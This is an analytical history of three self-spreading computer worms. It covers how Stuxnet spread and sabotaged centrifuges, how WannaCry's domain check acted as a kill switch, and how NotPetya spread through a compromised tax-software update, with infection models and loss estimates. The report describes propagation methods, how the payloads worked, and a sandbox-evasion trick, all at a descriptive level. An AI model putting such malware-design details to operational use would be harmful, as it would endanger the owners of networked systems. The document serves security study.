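Stuxnet got into Windows computers partly through the same flaw as Conficker, but its developers wanted to damage centrifuges at a single site, Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reports that the United States and Israel built the worm under a programme code-named Olympic Games. His sources were anonymous officials, and the United States had not admitted using cyberweapons when the article appeared. The developers restricted the worm in several ways, yet it infected about 100,000 computers.

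### Reaching computers with no internet connection

Small industrial computers made by Siemens, called programmable logic controllers, ran the centrifuges at Natanz. Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers running Siemens's Step 7 software. At sensitive sites these computers usually have no internet connection, a precaution known as an air gap, but people still carry USB sticks and laptops across the gap.

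The first known version of Stuxnet depended on such people. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version was circulating by November 2007 and spread only through infected Step 7 project files, so it could infect only computers with the Siemens software. Langner argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that somebody had to bring this version to the plant's engineers. He thinks the attackers later lost that access, or needed to reach parts of the plant that other contractors had installed, and therefore made the 2009 version spread by itself.

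Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reports that the later versions spread across local networks through the Conficker flaw, a flaw in the Windows printing service, shared folders and Siemens database software. They also copied themselves to USB sticks, and from March 2010 an infected stick could infect a computer as soon as someone viewed its contents. Symantec thinks the worm was meant to spread through an organisation's network first and then cross the air gap on a stick.

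Stuxnet's developers could not expect to control the worm once it had crossed the air gap. Infected computers with an internet connection contacted two command servers, but the most important targets probably had no connection. The developers therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. Copies on the same network also compared version numbers and passed on the newest version, so an update could reach a computer that was offline.

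The 2007 payload closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of normal readings to the control room. The 2009 payload sped the rotors up from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, which can break them.

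### The limits in the code

Some of Stuxnet's built-in limits restricted its spread. It deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers, and it copied itself from a computer to new sticks only within 21 days of infecting that computer. Unlike Code Red, Slammer and Conficker, it did not probe random internet addresses. It was set to stop infecting computers after 24 June 2012, and its attack on the printing service expired a year earlier.

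The 2007 version also had an end date. According to McDonald and colleagues, it stopped infecting computers on 4 July 2009. Stuxnet's developers compiled the replacement 12 days earlier, on 22 June, which suggests they used end dates to retire old versions.

The payload in the 2009 version altered a controller only if it was a particular Siemens model connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of electric motors, from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It then checked that the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that includes the centrifuges' normal speed of 1,050 revolutions a second. The payload recorded at least almost 13 days of normal operation before it acted.

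### How far it spread

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. From 20 July, Symantec monitored traffic from infected computers to the worm's command servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, behind more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 per cent of the computers were in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 elsewhere.

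The count is better than most Conficker counts because each infected computer reported its name as well as its address. It still missed every computer that could not reach the servers, including air-gapped ones. New reports from Iran also stopped on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the connections. Later figures are higher. The Washington Examiner's *Stuxnet Deactivates Itself, Iranians Crow* (2012) cites a newspaper report of more than 130,000 infected computers, and Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) refers to hundreds of thousands without explaining the figure.

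Stuxnet therefore infected more computers than Slammer, though over about a year, and far fewer than Conficker.

### The first five organisations

Each copy of Stuxnet carried a list of the computers it had passed through, with their names and the time of each infection. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used these lists to reconstruct about 12,000 infections. All of them traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The lists contained 1,800 different network names, so the worm had spread far beyond those five organisations.

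Symantec did not name the organisations, but Kaspersky, another antivirus company, worked out who they were from the network names in its own samples.

| Organisation | Business | First infected | Infected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Industrial automation | June 2009 | April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009 | March and May 2010 |
| Neda | Industrial automation | July 2009 | |
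| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 | |
| Kala Electric (probable) | Centrifuge manufacture | May 2010 | |

These companies were good choices for reaching Natanz because they employed people likely to work with Siemens controllers or centrifuges. The attackers seem to have chosen them in advance. Stuxnet infected Foolad Technic only 12 hours after the attackers compiled the first 2009 version, which Kaspersky considered too soon for a USB stick to have travelled from them to the company. Symantec's Liam O Murchu told the Iran Times that the attackers knew whom they wanted to infect before they had finished the code.

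Most of the spread came from one of the ten initial infections. The March 2010 version, which the attackers planted only at Behpajooh, accounts for 69 per cent of the infections Symantec traced. On 24 April it reached a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. From there it spread to thousands of computers within two or three months, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. As far as Kaspersky's records show, the infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed never left those companies.

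The version of the worm cannot fully explain the difference, because the April 2010 version was almost identical to the March one and the attackers planted it at Behpajooh as well, but it hardly spread from there. Symantec suggests that the March infection may have started in a less secure department, or that its own samples are unrepresentative. Kaspersky attributes the difference to the steelmaker's many computers and its dealings with dozens of other companies. If so, the steelmaker acted as a hub, as in network models of epidemics.

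The limit of three infections per USB stick could not prevent this spread, because it applied to each stick and not to each computer. If every infected computer passed the worm to one stick, and every stick infected three more computers, the tenth round of infections alone would add 59,049 computers (3¹⁰). Real sticks rarely infected that many, but a worm can grow as long as each infected computer infects more than one other on average, and a limit of three per stick allows that. Symantec describes no similar cap on the number of computers the worm could infect over a network.

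### Whether the spread was a mistake

The officials who spoke to Sanger blamed a programming error. They said that in the summer of 2010 the worm spread from the centrifuges' controllers to an engineer's computer. When the engineer left Natanz and went online, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. One of those who briefed President Obama said, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis", and Vice President Biden also blamed the Israelis. Sanger writes that it is unclear who introduced the error.

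Langner, who runs an industrial control system security company, calls this a good story that "cannot be true". An infected controller holds only the worm's payload, not the part that spreads, so an engineer's computer could not catch Stuxnet from it. The worm also could not attack random computers over the internet. It moved between computers that shared a network or USB sticks. In Langner's account, contractors carried it from Natanz to their other clients, where other contractors picked it up. Some companies linked their offices in different countries through private connections over the internet, so a "local" network could span continents.

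*Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes an interview in which Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens' programming tools, made the same objections. Constantine overstated his case when he said the worm "never was widespread", and he dated its last revision to March 2010, although Symantec found one from April. He later acknowledged that he was not an expert on industrial control systems and might have some details wrong, but his point about the controllers does not depend on those details.

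The infection records are also inconsistent with the officials' account. The attackers released Stuxnet at outside companies, not inside Natanz, so that it would find its way into the plant, and it was already spreading from Behpajooh to other Iranian networks in April. The records cover only 12,000 of about 100,000 infections. An engineer's laptop could also have caught the worm from another Windows computer at the plant and carried it out, but the worm would then have been working as designed.

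The officials were partly right that a change to the program mattered. The March 2010 version, which caused most of the traced infections, was the first that could infect a computer when someone merely viewed the contents of a USB stick. This feature was deliberate and it worked. Kaspersky's 2014 article still attributes the wider spread to "certain errors or design flaws" but does not identify any.

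It is harder to tell whether the attackers expected the worm to spread so far. In his first reply to Sanger's article, Langner suspected that one of the sources was blaming others for a "non-anticipated side effect of a design feature". By 2013 he had concluded that the attackers anticipated the spread and accepted it, because the worm sent them the name and address of each computer it infected. That is weak evidence, since they would also have wanted those reports to track its progress towards Natanz. Symantec calls the extra infections unintentional but thinks the attackers may have considered them necessary. The limit on USB sticks shows that the attackers cared how far the worm spread, so they probably expected it to circulate among Iranian contractors and underestimated how many other companies those contractors were connected to.

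### Damage at Natanz and elsewhere

The officials told Sanger that the last of a series of attacks, a few weeks after the worm's discovery, put nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges out of action. The US government estimated internally that the attacks set Iran back by 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government doubted this.

Natanz lost many centrifuges even without sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a plant with 5,000 centrifuges would lose 1,000 to ordinary failures in two years. The institute also found that enriched uranium production rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher, although it remained far below what the centrifuges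 were designed to achieve. These figures cover an earlier period than the attack Sanger describes, so they do not refute his account, but Iran still increased production during the worm's first months.

Langner also estimates a setback of about two years, and argues that the attackers never intended to destroy the plant. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, so it could have replaced most or all of its operating machines. He thinks the aim was to wear out the centrifuges and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. Sanger's sources agree that this was part of the plan, and one said Iran had dismissed some of its staff. Langner cautions, however, that outsiders do not know how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

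Outside Natanz, Stuxnet is not known to have sabotaged any equipment. Most infected computers were not connected to a Siemens controller, and sabotage through the rest required a particular controller model with particular converters and motors running at a particular speed. Owners still had to clean their computers, Microsoft had to patch four flaws, and the issuer of two stolen digital certificates had to revoke them. The spread also let anyone study the worm. Langner thinks it taught other attackers how to take control of industrial equipment, and that they could reuse its methods against power stations or chemical plants, which are far more standardised than Natanz.

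The limits on Stuxnet's spread failed, although the same team had written limits on its payload that held. The payload could check whether it had reached its target because the controller stored a list of the attached devices. The spreading code could not distinguish an Iranian contractor's computer from one in Belarus, so the team had to restrict it with infection counts and cutoff dates, which were the same everywhere.

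According to Sanger, the Americans tested the payload on centrifuges of the same type Iran used, which Libya had surrendered in 2003. They could not have tested the worm's spread this way, because no laboratory could have reproduced the working habits of the engineers at hundreds of companies. The payload was so precisely targeted that even a small change in the layout of the plant could have made the 2007 version useless, and Iran did later make such changes. But this precision is the reason that a worm in 155 countries did so little damage. NotPetya, another state's weapon, spread too far in 2017 and did severe damage well outside Ukraine, its intended target.

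### After the end date

Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They told him that it was unclear how much Iran knew and that the worm was still causing disruption, and he let the attacks continue. Langner argues that the attackers could not have stopped the sabotage anyway, because the worm had no function to remove its payload from a controller. While the command servers worked, the attackers could have sent a removal program to infected Windows computers that were online. They lost that option, and all control of Stuxnet, in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers.

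The end date was therefore the only limit that could still take effect everywhere. It was a simple kill switch, a condition that, once met, stops a program from running or spreading. WannaCry also had a kill switch, though an accidental one. Kaspersky's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* (2012) found the date in the worm's settings. SecurityWeek's *After Stuxnet Dies, Iran's State Media Calls It Failure* (2012) reports that Costin Raiu of Kaspersky thought the worm's creators had planned to update it by June 2011 and to retire or replace it by June 2012.

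Stuxnet's kill date stopped the worm from spreading but did not remove it. O Murchu explains in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that the program still starts on an infected computer, checks the date and no longer copies itself to USB sticks. It uses the computer's own clock, so a machine set to the wrong date could go on infecting others, as happened with Code Red. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld (2012) that Stuxnet was "neutered, rather than dead", because controllers that already had the payload would continue to damage centrifuges.

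Stuxnet had mostly stopped spreading before its end date in June 2012. Byres thought that antivirus software had ended most of the spread within a month of the worm's discovery. That is probably too early, since Symantec was still recording new infected addresses in Iran two months after the discovery. But according to the newspaper report cited by the Washington Examiner, Stuxnet was still active on only a few hundred computers in June 2012. Conficker, by contrast, still spreads in factories, often on USB sticks. Stuxnet was designed for such places, so its end date may have helped most on old industrial computers that antivirus software never reached.

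## WannaCry and its kill switch, 2017

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom for them. It spread around the world on Friday 12 May 2017 and did most of its damage in about seven hours, until a British researcher registered a domain name he had found in its code. The domain acted as a kill switch, which WannaCry's developers probably never meant to include. Stuxnet's developers, by contrast, had chosen their worm's end date in advance.

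### From the NSA to the public

WannaCry got into computers with EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Conficker had attacked the same part of Windows through a different flaw. Halstead and Righetti cite press reports that developing EternalBlue took NSA analysts nearly a year, and they say the agency then used it in secret for at least five years. They estimate that development cost between $100,000 and $1 million, assuming one to five people did the work.

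Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. According to Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world*, Microsoft nearly always credits whoever discovered a flaw, but this time it named nobody. Exactly a month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of hacking tools, including EternalBlue and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an intruder run further programs on a machine. No government has publicly identified the group, though many people suspect Russian intelligence.

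WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak and used both tools, but its ransomware component was older. *WannaCry* (2017), an article by Kryptos Logic, the security company that runs the kill switch, describes a February version that shared an unusual function with malware linked to the Lazarus group, hackers associated with North Korea. The function disguised the malware's traffic as an ordinary encrypted connection. Kryptos Logic cautioned that somebody else could have copied the function, but in December the US government formally blamed North Korea.

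WannaCry's developers therefore seem to have needed only about a month to turn existing ransomware into a worm, once someone else had developed the exploit. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that obtaining exploits of this quality is the main obstacle to building such worms.

### The outbreak and the health service

The first infected computers were active by about 8 am UTC. Each copy of the worm probed other machines on its local network and random addresses on the internet, and it spread without anyone opening an email or clicking a link. Victims found a note demanding $300 in bitcoin. The usual estimate is 200,000 to 230,000 infected computers. Kryptos Logic thinks the 200,000 figure came from its own sinkhole, and estimates that the worm encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines before the kill switch took effect.

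Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, reports that more than 97 per cent of detections during the outbreak came from Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months. Early accounts had blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, but when Kryptos Logic tried to infect XP machines over a network, the machines crashed instead of becoming infected.

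The best-documented harm was to the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where organisations called trusts run the hospitals. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts. WannaCry locked staff at 34 of them out of computers or equipment. The other 46 had problems because, for example, they had switched off email as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices.

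Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the real total at about 19,000. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom. Estimates of the cost range from £5.9 million, which covers only hospitals and other specialist care, to £92 million.

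NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April, but nobody checked whether they had done so. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Like CERT after the Morris worm, it could give advice but not enforce it. The National Audit Office also notes that properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even where computers lacked the patch.

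Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions. NHS England thinks the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the kill switch took effect. If so, trusts elsewhere escaped largely by luck.

### Signs of unfinished work

Ransomware normally creates a separate payment address for each victim so that the attackers can tell who has paid. WannaCry gave every victim one of the same three addresses. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who registered the domain, told the podcaster Jack Rhysider in 2025 that this was a bug that made the worm "essentially a file shredder". He also said many signs in the code suggested that the worm was unfinished and had got out early. Analysts quickly warned the public that paying would not bring their files back, and the attackers earned less than $100,000.

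The payment fault is good evidence that the program was unfinished but weaker evidence that its release was an accident, because its developers had a reason to hurry. More people were installing the patch every day, so a polished version released in the summer would have infected fewer computers.

### How a domain name stopped the worm

Whenever WannaCry started on a computer, it first tried to connect to a web address with a long string of meaningless letters. The worm quit if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to spread and encrypt files. On the morning of 12 May nobody had registered the domain, so the connection always failed.

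Hutchins worked for Kryptos Logic and wrote under the name MalwareTech. His account from the following day, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), describes how he came home from lunch at about 2.30 pm British time, obtained a copy of the worm and saw it contact an unregistered domain. He took the domain for a command channel and registered it, as he had done with several thousand other malware domains in the previous year. He planned to point it at a sinkhole, count the infected machines and look for a way to disrupt them.

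Hutchins's registration of the domain stopped the worm about seven hours after the outbreak began, but he did not know this. An analyst at another company asked him for a copy of the worm and could not get it to run. At about 6.30 pm a colleague who had been reading the code told Hutchins that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins then saw that Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had concluded the opposite. He ran the worm again and nothing happened. When he made the domain unreachable from his test machine, the worm encrypted the files. The National Audit Office dates the kill switch to the evening, which is when people learned of it.

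Kryptos Logic objected to newspaper stories calling its researcher Marcus Hutchins an "accidental hero", since registering domains used by malware was his job. The objection is fair, but he did not expect the registration to stop WannaCry.

### Why the check was there

WannaCry's authors have never explained the domain check, and researchers have proposed two purposes for it. The first is to let the authors stop the worm if something went wrong. It would have been a poor safeguard, because anyone who read the code could stop the worm by registering the domain. Conficker's authors, by contrast, had signed their updates so that nobody else could control their worm.

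Hutchins and Mackenzie both favour the second explanation, that the check was meant to hide the worm from researchers. Analysts often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that imitates the internet. Some sandboxes answer every request, even for domains that do not exist. Malware can therefore detect a sandbox by contacting an unregistered domain, and quit if it gets an answer. The Necurs malware did this with five randomly chosen domains. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so when Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach it behaved as if it were in a sandbox.

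This explanation accounts for more of the evidence, including why WannaCry's authors left the domain unregistered. Halstead and Righetti also suggest that the check might be left over from unfinished work, which is compatible with either purpose.

### Networks the kill switch could not protect

The kill switch stopped a copy of the worm only if that copy could reach the domain. Security teams routinely block domains that malware contacts, which is usually sensible, and some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked this one. On networks that did, the connection failed and the worm went on encrypting files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped by making sure that defenders did not mistake Hutchins's sinkhole for a criminal server.

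Many companies also let their computers reach the web only through an intermediary called a proxy server. The code that Kryptos Logic published in a follow-up article in December shows the worm trying to connect directly, which would fail on such a network too.

The kill switch also did not stop copies that were already running. The worm checked the kill switch only when it started, so these copies could keep probing for up to 24 hours, or until the computer restarted.

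The kill switch also worked only while someone kept the domain online, whereas Stuxnet's end date needed no upkeep. In the first days, attackers flooded the sinkhole with traffic, some of it from the Mirai botnet. If the server had gone down, the check would have failed everywhere and the worm would have resumed spreading. Kryptos Logic kept the server running and received offers of help from Amazon and Cloudflare.

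### How far it might have spread

Halstead and Righetti estimate what would have happened without the kill switch. They start from 230,000 infected computers after seven hours and assume that the number doubled every 1.2 hours. They count as possible targets the roughly 400 million computers then running Windows 8 or earlier. All of these would have been vulnerable only if nobody had installed the patch, for instance if Microsoft had not yet known about the flaw.

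The 400 million targets are about 1,740 times the starting number of infections, or just under 11 doublings, so plain doubling would reach all of them in about 13 more hours. In the simple epidemic model, with β = ln2/1.2, or about 0.58 an hour, only about half would be infected by then. If i₀ is the share infected at the start, plain doubling reaches the whole pool when i₀e^(βt) equals 1, and the model's infected share at that point is 1/(2−i₀), which is almost exactly half.

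| Hours after the kill switch would have taken effect | Plain doubling | Epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| 4 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| 8 | 23 million | 22 million |
| 10 | 74 million | 63 million |
| 13 | 420 million (more than exist) | 205 million |
| 16 | | 342 million |

The two columns barely differ for the first eight hours, so the choice of model matters only once the worm has reached tens of millions of machines.

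The real figure would have been lower than 205 million because people had been installing the patch for two months. If half the 400 million had it, the worm would have reached half of the remaining 200 million after just under 12 hours. Many unpatched machines were also behind firewalls, so the worm could not reach them with random probes from the internet and first had to find another way into the network.

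Defenders would have responded too. Halstead and Righetti expect the spread to slow substantially once a third to a half of vulnerable machines are infected, which would give them more time to disconnect and patch. In the NHS, disconnecting was faster than patching. Many trusts shut systems down on the first day, but only 44 per cent of general practices had installed the necessary patches by Sunday evening, two days later.

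The 1.2-hour doubling time is uncertain. If infections doubled at that rate from the start, the worm must have begun with about 4,000 infected computers to reach 230,000 in seven hours. If it began with one, infections must have doubled about every 24 minutes. The attackers may have started with a long list of targets, or growth may have been fast at first and then slowed. With steady doubling every 24 minutes, the worm would have reached the whole pool in a little over four hours, leaving defenders far less time.

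Halstead and Righetti's evidence that the growth was exponential comes from *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022), which recorded 15 WannaCry outbreaks on virtual machines. These took place inside a local network, so they provide little evidence about speed across the internet. The infected machines paused for varying periods between attacks, whereas the simple model assumes a steady rate of attack, and a model with a "dormant" state fitted the data better. In that model, β is the infection rate of an active machine and μ is the rate at which active machines recover. Dormant machines always become active again, so the pauses slow the worm without changing whether it dies out, which depends only on whether β is greater than μ.

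Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch averted 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections" in the first two weeks. This figure can count the same computer many times, because once the kill switch domain was registered, a new copy of the worm quit without installing itself, and an unpatched computer could catch it again. The company estimated that 2 to 3 million machines were in this position. It also guessed that without the kill switch WannaCry might have infected tens of millions or more.

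As released, the worm would more plausibly have infected tens of millions of computers than 200 million. Halstead and Righetti consider a scenario from the insurer Lloyd's the closest to a worst-case WannaCry. It assumed that a worm would encrypt about 30 million computers, though that worm arrived by email. Halstead and Righetti also reject the trillions of dollars in damage that would follow if infections simply kept doubling.

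### The copies that survived

The kill switch prevented the damage but did not fix the flaw, and many organisations did not notice that they had a problem. Kryptos Logic describes one organisation that escaped infection in the first 72 hours, had a single infection on 18 May and had produced almost 150,000 contacts with the sinkhole by 25 May. Conficker's defenders had the same difficulty, because making a worm harmless also removes much of the reason to clean it up.

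By December the sinkhole had recorded about 900 million contacts, and the monthly number was still rising. One cause was that companies set up new computers from copies of Windows made before the patch, so an infected computer on the same network could reach a new one before it had downloaded its updates.

Hutchins warned on the first weekend that anybody could remove the check and release the worm again. Altered copies appeared within days. Some looked for a different domain, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered one of these domains on 15 May. Kryptos Logic thought that somebody with basic skills had edited the original file, and did not understand why they had kept a kill switch.

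Other copies of WannaCry had no working kill switch. Between October and December 2018, Sophos products blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect customers' computers with WannaCry. Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions of the file among them, and the original appeared only 40 times. He obtained 2,725 of the versions, which accounted for nearly 98 per cent of the detections. All of them bypassed the kill switch and contained a damaged archive where the encryption program should have been, so they spread without encrypting anything.

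The most common version had existed since 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak. The edits appeared to have been made to the compiled file, not the source code, so the original authors probably did not make them. This version could have become common without anyone planning it, because copies without a kill switch could spread where the original quit, and copies with a broken payload gave computer owners no reason to look for them. A version that encrypted files would have been noticed, as the Morris worm was when it overloaded machines.

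Mackenzie thinks the harmless versions gave some protection, because WannaCry skips computers that already have it. This is doubtful, because Kryptos Logic concluded from the code that the worm attacks vulnerable machines whether or not they are already infected. The original version also survived. Jamie Hankins, who worked on the kill switch with Hutchins, said that the switch prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. Sophos's figures hardly show the original, possibly because they include only attacks on Sophos customers.

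In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry got into the factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It didn't encrypt anything, but the interruption to production was still expensive.

WannaCry was still the ransomware family that Trend Micro detected most often in 2021, according to ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*. In the second quarter of 2026 it was the most common named family in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*, accounting for 7.14 per cent of the 71,860 users attacked by ransomware, or about 5,100 people. Kaspersky counts attacks that its software blocked, so these figures do not show how many machines are still infected. WannaCry also ranks high partly because modern ransomware gangs choose their victims, while a worm attacks any machine it can reach.

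## NotPetya and the cost of a weapon that spread too far, 2017

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, another worm that used EternalBlue broke out in Ukraine and reached companies around the world within hours. It showed victims a ransom note, but its developers could not restore the files. Researchers called it NotPetya because it imitated Petya, a ransomware program from 2016.

In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the White House did the same within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of writing parts of the worm. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), describes the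 release in detail, but its contents are accusations, not a court's findings.

### An update to accounting software

Many firms in Ukraine use the program M.E.Doc to send tax information to the government. Each copy regularly contacts the maker's server to check for updates. According to the indictment, the officers gained access to the program's code and hid their own instructions in three updates, on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June. Customers installed these updates because they trusted the supplier.

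The first of these updates collected the identification numbers that Ukraine gives to every organisation doing business there, and the officers looked up some of the numbers to see who had installed it. On 27 June, between 12.14 and 3.31 pm Moscow time, they rerouted traffic meant for the update server to a server in France, which sent out NotPetya. After that, the worm had to spread by itself.

NotPetya looked for other computers on the same network and logged in to them with stolen passwords. If that failed, it used the EternalBlue or EternalRomance exploit. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains why this made patching much less useful. The worm could enter one unpatched computer, take an administrator's password from its memory and use it to enter patched ones. In the epidemic models, a patched machine leaves the pool of targets for good, but NotPetya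 could still infect a patched machine if a less protected one held its password.

### Why the worm crossed borders

WannaCry probed random internet addresses, whereas NotPetya spread only through networks that an infected computer was already connected to. Halstead and Righetti think it would have done far more damage if it had also spread between unconnected networks. It still spread beyond Ukraine because many companies with an office there ran a single network for their operations worldwide.

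Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Ukrainian operation. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that the worm crippled the company's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. Maersk later reinstalled about 49,000 PCs and servers. If the worm had spread from one computer to half that number in an hour, infections would have doubled about every four minutes, too fast for administrators to intervene.

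At Maersk's terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gate system stopped working, and staff switched to paper. The company still handled about 80 per cent of its normal volume, mostly by hand. It estimated its losses at about $300 million.

Maersk was lucky to recover as quickly as it did. Large Windows networks rely on servers called domain controllers, which store the records of who may use what. Halstead and Righetti, citing the journalist Andy Greenberg, report that one backup controller in Ghana survived because a blackout had taken it offline shortly before the attack. Over ten days Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. A speaker at the Black Hat security conference, quoted by Zeus News, concluded that even very large networks need offline backups.

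The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. A single global network is cheaper to run, but it also let the worm spread from Kyiv to New Jersey.

The worm could also spread between organisations with connected networks, so it reached some that had no need for Ukrainian tax software, such as Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. According to the indictment, Heritage Valley was first infected about two hours after the release began, through a connection with another organisation that already had the worm. It lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and some administrative systems for almost a month.

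### What was intended and what was foreseen

The main target was clearly Ukraine. The officers chose software that only firms doing business there needed, and they released the worm on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. The indictment accuses the same unit of cutting power to more than 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015 and attacking the country's finance ministry in 2016.

The officers also had good reason to expect victims outside Ukraine. M.E.Doc's users included subsidiaries of well-known multinationals, whose names the officers could look up. The server in France received identification numbers from each computer that contacted it, so in principle the officers could have withheld the worm from foreign companies, but the indictment mentions no attempt to do so. Prosecutors also allege that the officers designed NotPetya to spread to connected networks belonging to others.

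Crosignani and colleagues call the wider spread inadvertent, while the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" (The Japan Times, 2018). Both descriptions could be right if the officers expected some damage abroad and did not care how much. It seems less likely that they planned its full extent. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the worm had infected Russian computers too (Fortune, 2018). Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, because a worm that follows business connections would probably reach Russian firms whoever released it. They are better evidence that the officers could not control where the worm went.

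The indictment also alleges that some of them celebrated after the release. They clearly thought the attack had gone well, but may not yet have known how far it had spread.

Stuxnet's payload acted only on the equipment it was built to attack. The indictment describes no similar check in NotPetya, which encrypted files on the computers it reached, whether they belonged to a Ukrainian bank or an American hospital.

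### Counting the cost

The best-documented losses are those that companies reported themselves. Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles and found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia with usable data. These companies' reported losses, including Merck's $670 million and FedEx's $400 million, total $1.8 billion.

The economists then looked for harm further along the supply chain. They identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies and compared their profits, before and after the attack, with those of firms of similar size in the same industry and country. They found no significant effect on suppliers, but customers lost profits, particularly those with fewer than five suppliers in the affected industry. The economists estimate the total loss to customers at $7.3 billion.

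This second figure is much less reliable than the first, although the study is good evidence that customers lost money. It found that customers' annual profits, as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical profit. The summary statistics imply that these customers had assets of about $9.1 trillion, so the loss would be $118 billion a year, far too much to blame on a few weeks' trouble at eight suppliers. The published $7.3 billion matches 1.3 per cent of the customers' profits of about $558 billion. The economists call their figure conservative, but they seem to have confused percentage points of assets with a percentage of profits.

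| Estimate | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, eight companies (Crosignani and colleagues) | $1.8 billion | Losses the companies reported |
| NotPetya, their customers (Crosignani and colleagues) | $7.3 billion | Profits compared with similar firms |
| NotPetya, worldwide (Halstead and Righetti) | $2.6 billion | A Ukrainian minister's figure, scaled up |
| NotPetya, worldwide (Halstead and Righetti) | about $17 billion | The economists' total, adjusted for the victims they left out |
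| NotPetya, worldwide (White House) | $10 billion | No published calculation |
| WannaCry, worldwide (Halstead and Righetti) | $1 billion to $4 billion | Health service costs and NotPetya's cost per infection |

The White House's 2018 statement on NotPetya mentioned only "billions of dollars" in damage. Halstead and Righetti trace the $10 billion estimate to Tom Bossert, the administration's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, and could find no calculation behind it.

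Their own lower estimate starts from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack cost 0.5 per cent of the country's GDP, or about $560 million. They divide this by an estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine and assume that an infection cost more in richer countries, in proportion to income per person, which makes it 17 times as much in Germany. The result is $2.6 billion worldwide, but the inputs are poor. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary calculations", and the infection count comes from one anonymous expert's observations.

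Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the economists' study and estimate damage on the order of $10 billion. They acknowledge that this could be too high, because rivals may have gained the sales that victims lost and some sales were only delayed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, governments and hospitals. Given the problem with the customers' losses, $10 billion is possible but poorly supported. The reported losses and the Ukrainian minister's figure add up to about $2.4 billion, and the real total was probably higher.

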